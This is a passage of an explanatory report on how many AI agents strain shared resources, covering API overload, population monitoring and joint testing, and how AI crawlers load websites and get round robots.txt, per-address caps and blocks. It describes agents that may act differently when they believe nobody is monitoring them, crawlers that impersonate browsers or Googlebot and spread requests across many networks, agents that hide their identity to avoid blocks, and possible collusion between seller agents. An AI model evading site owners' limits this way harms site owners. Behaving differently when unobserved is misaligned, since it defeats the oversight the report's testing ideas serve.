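Suppose 20 companies each run five of the assistants that call the shared API, and the server handles 100 requests a second. Each company's traffic rises from 4.5 to 4.95 requests a second, a 10% increase that none of them would worry about. The total rises from 90 to 99, which makes answers take ten times as long. Each company can see that the service has slowed, but not that all 20 of them caused it.

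Population monitoring combines records from all participants, such as the number and timing of requests, prices, supplier choices and incident reports. The operator of a single API already has some of these records, but it needs data from other organisations to notice, for example, that the same agents are overloading a database elsewhere.

| What the monitor measures | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
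| Total use compared with the sustainable rate | Over-use that no participant can see alone |
| Variance of total use ÷ sum of each agent's variance | Agents speeding up and slowing down together |
| Matching price changes or bids from separate sellers | Possible collusion |
| Which agents influence which others | Influence concentrated in a few agents |
| Share of participants below a minimum service | Starvation hidden by a good average |

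The variance ratio is about 1 if the agents' request rates vary independently. If 100 equally variable agents have an average correlation of 0.1, the ratio is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. So a correlation that would be hard to notice between any two agents is obvious in their combined request rate.

Participants may not want to share their data with competitors, and sellers could use the shared data to collude. But participants can sometimes pool information without sharing raw records. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Participants can also sign their logs cryptographically. A signature shows which participant signed a record and whether anyone has altered it since, though the record could have been false when it was signed.

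Under shared rules, members can require reporting. In an open environment, no operator handles all the agents' interactions, so reporting is voluntary and volunteers can pool only what they each see. An agent with something to hide would presumably not volunteer.

### Testing agents together

Monitoring detects problems after they start. To look for them earlier, organisations can test their agents jointly, letting them interact for a long time in a copy of the shared environment. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more. Testers can also introduce faults, such as late replies or contradictory data, and see whether the group recovers. If competitors won't take part, a company can build stand-ins for their agents, but the results will depend on how well it guessed those agents' behaviour.

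The test has to include enough agents. In the first example of the shared API, heavy calling became harmful only above 21 assistants, so a trial with 15 would have passed. The test also can't cover every combination of agents. If each of 20 companies has two versions of its agent, there are more than a million combinations, and each would need several runs because agents don't behave identically every time.

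A good test result can also go out of date, since a booking agent tested among a handful of rivals may face dozens six months later. An agent might also behave better because it is being tested. Testers can check for this by telling it in some runs that nobody is monitoring it and keeping everything else the same. If its behaviour changes, that suggests it acts differently when it thinks it is unmonitored, but if it doesn't, they still can't be sure what it will do when it has more to gain.

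### One arbiter or several authorities

In *AGENTREL04-BP01 Implement the arbiter agent pattern for coordinated multi-agent systems*, Amazon Web Services recommends using a single arbiter agent to settle conflicts between agents. Suppose one agent has locked a database and is waiting for a processor, while another has the processor and is waiting for the database. Neither can continue until the arbiter decides which has priority. The arbiter can also choose between conflicting decisions by comparing the agents' confidence, or order an agent to undo an action that broke a rule. If it can't resolve a case, it passes the case to a person.

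AWS warns that sending every interaction through the arbiter would make it a bottleneck, so the arbiter should act only when an agent asks. This works for a company running its own agents, but less well for competing principals, whose agents can exaggerate their priority or confidence. It would also miss the problem at the shared API, where the assistants have no dispute to bring to an arbiter because each is getting answers and none is blocking any other in particular.

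A single authority gives quick and consistent rulings. It can also favour its owner, like the cheating host in the simulated town, and everyone loses protection when it fails. Another option is to have three authorities vote and let any two decide. If each is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are out at once only 0.03% of the time, and one dishonest authority can't decide a case alone. But every ruling has to wait for a second vote, and the failures won't be independent if all three run on the same cloud service.

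Authorities can divide up the work as well as vote on decisions. The API's operator could throttle traffic immediately, while a panel chosen by the members could hear appeals and decide on expulsions. In open environments, Reid and colleagues expect governance to come from several independent bodies that participants join voluntarily. An agent could then look for the most lenient one. None of these bodies could stop a failure that spreads across many platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's business to try to stop one.

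### Who pays when nobody broke a rule

Identifying agents helps most when one of them has clearly done something wrong, such as spending more than its user allowed. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. Identifying them is much less useful when the harm comes from many actions that were each permitted.

When all 100 assistants call the API heavily, each one delays each other user by only half a second, so a claim against a single principal would not be worth bringing. It can be even harder to show who caused a sudden failure. Suppose the server crashes if more than 90 assistants call heavily at once, and all 100 do. It would still have crashed if any one of them had held back, so a rule that holds someone responsible only if the harm would not have happened without them would clear all 100.

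By default, the victims bear the loss, including people who don't use agents. Reid and colleagues describe this gap but don't propose changing the law. They suggest that organisations decide in advance who will answer for a system, for example its owner, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding a culprit afterwards. The proposals described earlier, for an accountable person behind every agent and for insurance backed by signed logs, don't fill the gap either, because they still depend on identifying a particular agent to blame.

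Members of a shared service could agree by contract who pays for an outage, for example by splitting the cost in proportion to each member's use at the time. They could also make the operator pay, which would give it a strong reason to prevent overload, though it might turn away harmless traffic to be safe. Neither arrangement automatically covers outsiders. In an open environment, where there may be no contract and no traceable owner, the victims will probably continue to bear the losses.

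## AI crawlers and websites: norms, limits and prices in practice

Websites already bear losses of this kind. AI companies run crawlers, programs that download web pages, to collect training data and keep search indexes current, so each company gains from fresher and more complete copies. The website pays for the bandwidth and the staff who keep it online.

Suppose a site has a million pages and a server that handles 100 requests a second. A company that downloads every page once a day sends about 12 requests a second, which does no harm. Ten such companies send about 116 a second and overload the server. If one company slows down, its copy goes out of date and the other nine still overload the server. If all ten shared a single copy, they would need only about 12 requests a second. Shared collections such as Common Crawl exist, but they give no company fresher data than its rivals.

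A website's owner can turn visitors away, but can't always tell who is visiting and usually wants search engines to come because they send readers. IT-Online cites a Cloudflare study in which Google crawled a site about 14 times for each visitor it sent. AI answers may reduce this traffic. *terms.txt* (2026) reports Pew Research Center data in which people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did, though Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

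Many crawlers are simple programs that follow fixed rules, and the companies that run them make the strategic choices. What we learn from crawlers about the load on websites and the companies' incentives applies directly to agents that plan. But these agents can also respond to a refusal or a price by deciding whether to pay, go elsewhere or look for a way around it, so evidence from crawlers may understate how inventive agents could become at evading limits.

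### Load and outages

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, told engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, that its bandwidth use had risen 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots. The bots crawled its bug tracker and code-review pages as well as its encyclopedias.

Bots also cost more per page view than people do. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in regional caches, which answer many readers' requests cheaply. Crawlers request rarely read pages more often than people do, so more of their requests reach the main data centres. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic, according to a 2025 Wikimedia Foundation post quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*. By those figures, a bot's page view causes on average at least 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

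Wikimedia's case shows that crawlers can be expensive to serve even when copyright is not in dispute. The images that bots were collecting carry open licences, as the foundation explained in a post reprinted by The Signpost (2025), so reuse was welcome. The foundation objected to the load, which kept its engineers busy blocking crawlers before readers noticed the effects.

Smaller sites have less capacity to spare. Willis and colleagues reported crawlers knocking small code-hosting sites offline. The crawlers did this by accident, but their traffic resembled a deliberate attack. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) cites several similar accounts, mostly from blog posts and news articles. These accounts are good evidence that outages happen, but not of how often they happen or which company caused each one.

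Estimates of total AI traffic depend on whose websites supply the data. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, takes that figure from the company 51Degrees. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 sites, attributes 35% of visits to bots and 28% of bot visits to AI, so AI makes up about 10% of all visits. The two estimates roughly agree, and both companies sell tools for identifying visitors.

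### robots.txt and who obeys it

Site owners have used robots.txt to state their wishes since 1994. The file below bans a crawler called ExampleBot from the whole site. It asks all others to stay out of the archive and to wait 30 seconds between pages:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

The IETF made robots.txt a formal standard in 2022, though the crawl-delay line is only a common custom. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores or never reads it.

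Kim and colleagues tested compliance on a busy website at their university in early 2025. They posted increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each and exempted eight bots, most of them from search engines. The table shows average compliance for some types of bot. SEO crawlers audit sites for search-engine optimisation, and headless browsers run without a screen under software control.

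| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| SEO crawlers | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots in the study | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots obey strict rules less often, but they scored each rule differently, which weakens the comparison. A bot that already paused for 30 seconds between pages complied with the delay rule without reading robots.txt. Under the full ban, every request for anything except robots.txt counted as a breach.

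Compliance varied widely between bots under the same rule. Under the full ban, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, complied completely, while ByteDance's Bytespider scored 3%. Fifteen of 47 bots never checked the file. Some breaches may also have come from impostors, since a scraper can call itself Googlebot to get Googlebot's privileges.

Known Agents reports much higher compliance, at 98.5%. Both results could be right. If a site bans only 1% of its pages, a bot that ignores the file and picks pages at random will still comply 99% of the time. The university site banned nearly everything, which is a harder test, but it was only one site.

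So the norm has restrained some large, named companies' training crawlers but done little about anonymous scrapers. A company that obeys it also gives up data that less careful rivals collect. Advocates of open access similarly complain that bans keep out careful archivists and researchers but not careless scrapers. Kim and colleagues cite Longpre and others' argument that these restrictions could degrade open training datasets. By September 2026, nearly four in ten of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, according to Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*.

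### Address caps and puzzles

A site can enforce a limit by counting requests from each internet address and refusing any above a cap. Like any quota per identity, this is weak against a crawler that uses many identities. If the cap is 60 requests an hour, a crawler with 10,000 addresses can still send 167 requests a second. A lower cap would begin to shut out people who share an address, as many do in offices and universities.

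Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI search services about pages on two websites they controlled, then read the server logs (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests came from one or two cloud networks. xAI's came from more than a thousand networks, under the names of ordinary browsers, with a median of six requests per question. Of 100 xAI requests checked by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so a site that blocked data centres would have missed most of them. The study doesn't establish why xAI spreads its requests, but a cap on requests per address would hardly affect them.

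The researchers also made their servers fail on purpose. The table shows how many requests each question then produced.

| Server's reply | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Access refused or page missing | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |
| Endless redirect (redirects followed) | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

An overloaded server can send a "Retry-After" instruction to wait before trying again, but no service followed it. This did no harm in Anthropic's case, because its software stopped after one temporary error. OpenAI's and xAI's extra requests would reach a server when it was least able to handle them.

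Many sites don't try to stop bots. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten of DataDome's test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, and some of those sites may have let the bots in on purpose.

A proof-of-work page, such as the one served by the open-source program Anubis, makes a visitor's browser solve a trial-and-error puzzle before the site loads. The puzzle is like the one in the identity test described earlier. Suppose it takes 65,536 attempts on average. An old phone that makes 50,000 attempts a second needs 1.3 seconds, while a server that makes ten million a second needs less than a hundredth of a second. Even if the server had to solve a new puzzle for each page, it would get through a million pages in under two hours. Making the puzzle 100 times harder would raise the server's time to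 about a week, but the phone's owner would wait more than two minutes.

The arithmetic therefore favours a determined crawler. A proof-of-work page may work mainly because many crawlers don't run the JavaScript that contains the puzzle. None of the services that Chen and colleagues tested read content that appeared only through JavaScript. Unless the site owner makes an exception, the page also blocks people who switch off JavaScript for privacy and well-behaved archive crawlers that don't run it. An agent that controls a real browser can pass. Kim and colleagues mention proof of work as a possible defence but did not test it.

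### Charging crawlers

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than 20% of websites, launched a system called pay per crawl in July 2025. A site owner can let each AI crawler in free, block it, or charge it a flat price per page across the whole site. The open standard x402 applies the same idea more widely. A program requests a page, the server replies with a price, and the program pays before it gets the page. Payment is usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar.

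A price could discourage wasteful crawling. At a cent a page, downloading a million-page site costs $10,000. A company that did this daily would pay $3.65 million a year, compared with $120,000 for monthly visits, so it would have good reason to find out which pages had changed. But the price works better as payment for content than as a way to control congestion, because it is the same for a cached page as for one that strains the main server, and it doesn't rise when the site is busy.

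There is little evidence yet of what pay per crawl earns. It was still in closed beta in December 2026, and nobody publishes what crawler operators pay, according to WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026). WotWP also notes that if an operator refuses to pay, its crawler doesn't get the page. Charging therefore depends on blocking, and an operator whose crawler can get around the block has no reason to pay.

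A per-page charge also doesn't cover later uses of the page. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would move towards paying publishers for use, because a crawler can download an article once and an AI company can use it a thousand times (TechCentral.ie, *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts*, 2026). Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one user's question from a page they had fetched for another. This reuse reduces the load on the site, but the site's owner can't see how many answers came from a copy, so a fair payment would depend on the AI company's own records.

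Private licensing has progressed further. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. They expect that licensing won't fully replace lost revenue, even though they write for Cloudflare, which profits from this market. Large publishers can negotiate such deals, but a small site may have nothing that an AI company would miss. Thousands of separate negotiations would be expensive for an AI company, and one that pays is at a disadvantage if its rivals crawl for free.

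Machine-readable licences could make small deals cheaper. Cloudflare's version adds a line to robots.txt that can, for example, permit search but not AI training. *terms.txt* proposes a fuller format for consent and payment. Both let site owners state more precisely what they want, but neither can stop a crawler that ignores them. Digiday reported that publishers welcomed Cloudflare's format but worried about enforcement.

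### Verified crawlers and the power to block them

A site has to identify crawlers before it can block some and charge others. A crawler normally gives its name in a line of text, as an IETF draft on good crawler behaviour recommends, but anyone can copy that text. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth adds a cryptographic signature that proves who sent the request, though it doesn't show what the company will do with the page.

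Cloudflare can punish a crawler that misbehaves. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that a bot must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access if it wants "Verified" status, and that Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. A crawler that lost this status would lose access to many sites at once, a much heavier penalty than any single site owner could impose. Lee and Becker admit that the system may not work for people who can't risk being identifiable. It also gives one company great power over who may read the web, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers.

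Even Cloudflare has limited leverage over the largest search engines. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and AI training. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would block these crawlers on sites that blocked training. Those sites would have disappeared from search results, and Google alone supplies about 88% of referrals, by Cloudflare's count.

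Cloudflare dropped its plan to block Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Owners can now choose a setting that writes "no training" into robots.txt but still admits the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). Google and Apple honour such requests, and Microsoft plans to support the new rule from early 2027 (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*). The same setting blocks the training crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Owners gained a choice, but the arrangement favours established search companies over newcomers, because the companies that owners depend on most are only asked not to train, while the others are blocked.

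### Agents that browse for a user

A growing share of AI traffic comes from software that fetches a page because someone has just asked a question. Chen and colleagues note that these fetches increased more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. People now disagree about whether such software should obey rules for crawlers.

OpenAI states that robots.txt "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, because a person starts each fetch. In early 2025, Kim and colleagues had listed OpenAI as promising that ChatGPT-User would respect the file, and ChatGPT-User obeyed their full ban. In Chen and colleagues' tests, neither OpenAI's nor xAI's software requested robots.txt. Anthropic says its software follows the file even when a user starts the fetch, and in these tests it had checked the file within the previous hour for 99.9% of page requests. The test sites allowed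 every crawler, so the study didn't test whether any software would break a ban after reading it.

OpenAI's argument has some force. Anyone allowed to open a page in a browser can reasonably ask software to open it for them, and people with poor eyesight may depend on this help. Site owners reply that the software takes the text without showing the user any advertisements, and that one question can cause several requests to a site. The comparison with a browser is also weaker when a company keeps the page to answer other people's questions, as a search crawler does.

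Courts have begun to consider agents that act inside a user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the injunction that August. It held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking law, as Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports.

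The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Yang (杨, 2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, explains that the assistant runs in the user's browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, so only the user's computer contacts Amazon. ChatGPT-User contacts websites from cloud networks, so the same reasoning may not protect it.

The court warned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place. The case was partly about identity, because Perplexity had chosen not to announce that an AI agent was using the browser. The case did not settle whether a platform may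 block a tool that a customer has chosen.

Since 15 September, Cloudflare has by default blocked recognisable agents from opening pages with advertisements on newly added sites. This gives agents a reason to avoid being recognised. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that websites can often detect browsing agents by their behaviour, but that challenge pages don't reliably stop them.

Offering paid access would give an agent more reason to identify itself. In *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*, Mohanadasan (2026) set such a price on his own website, and Claude paid it. This shows that the payment works technically, but the test covered only one willing agent on one site. An agent told to keep costs down might look for the same facts on a free site or, if it could, return in an ordinary browser without identifying itself.
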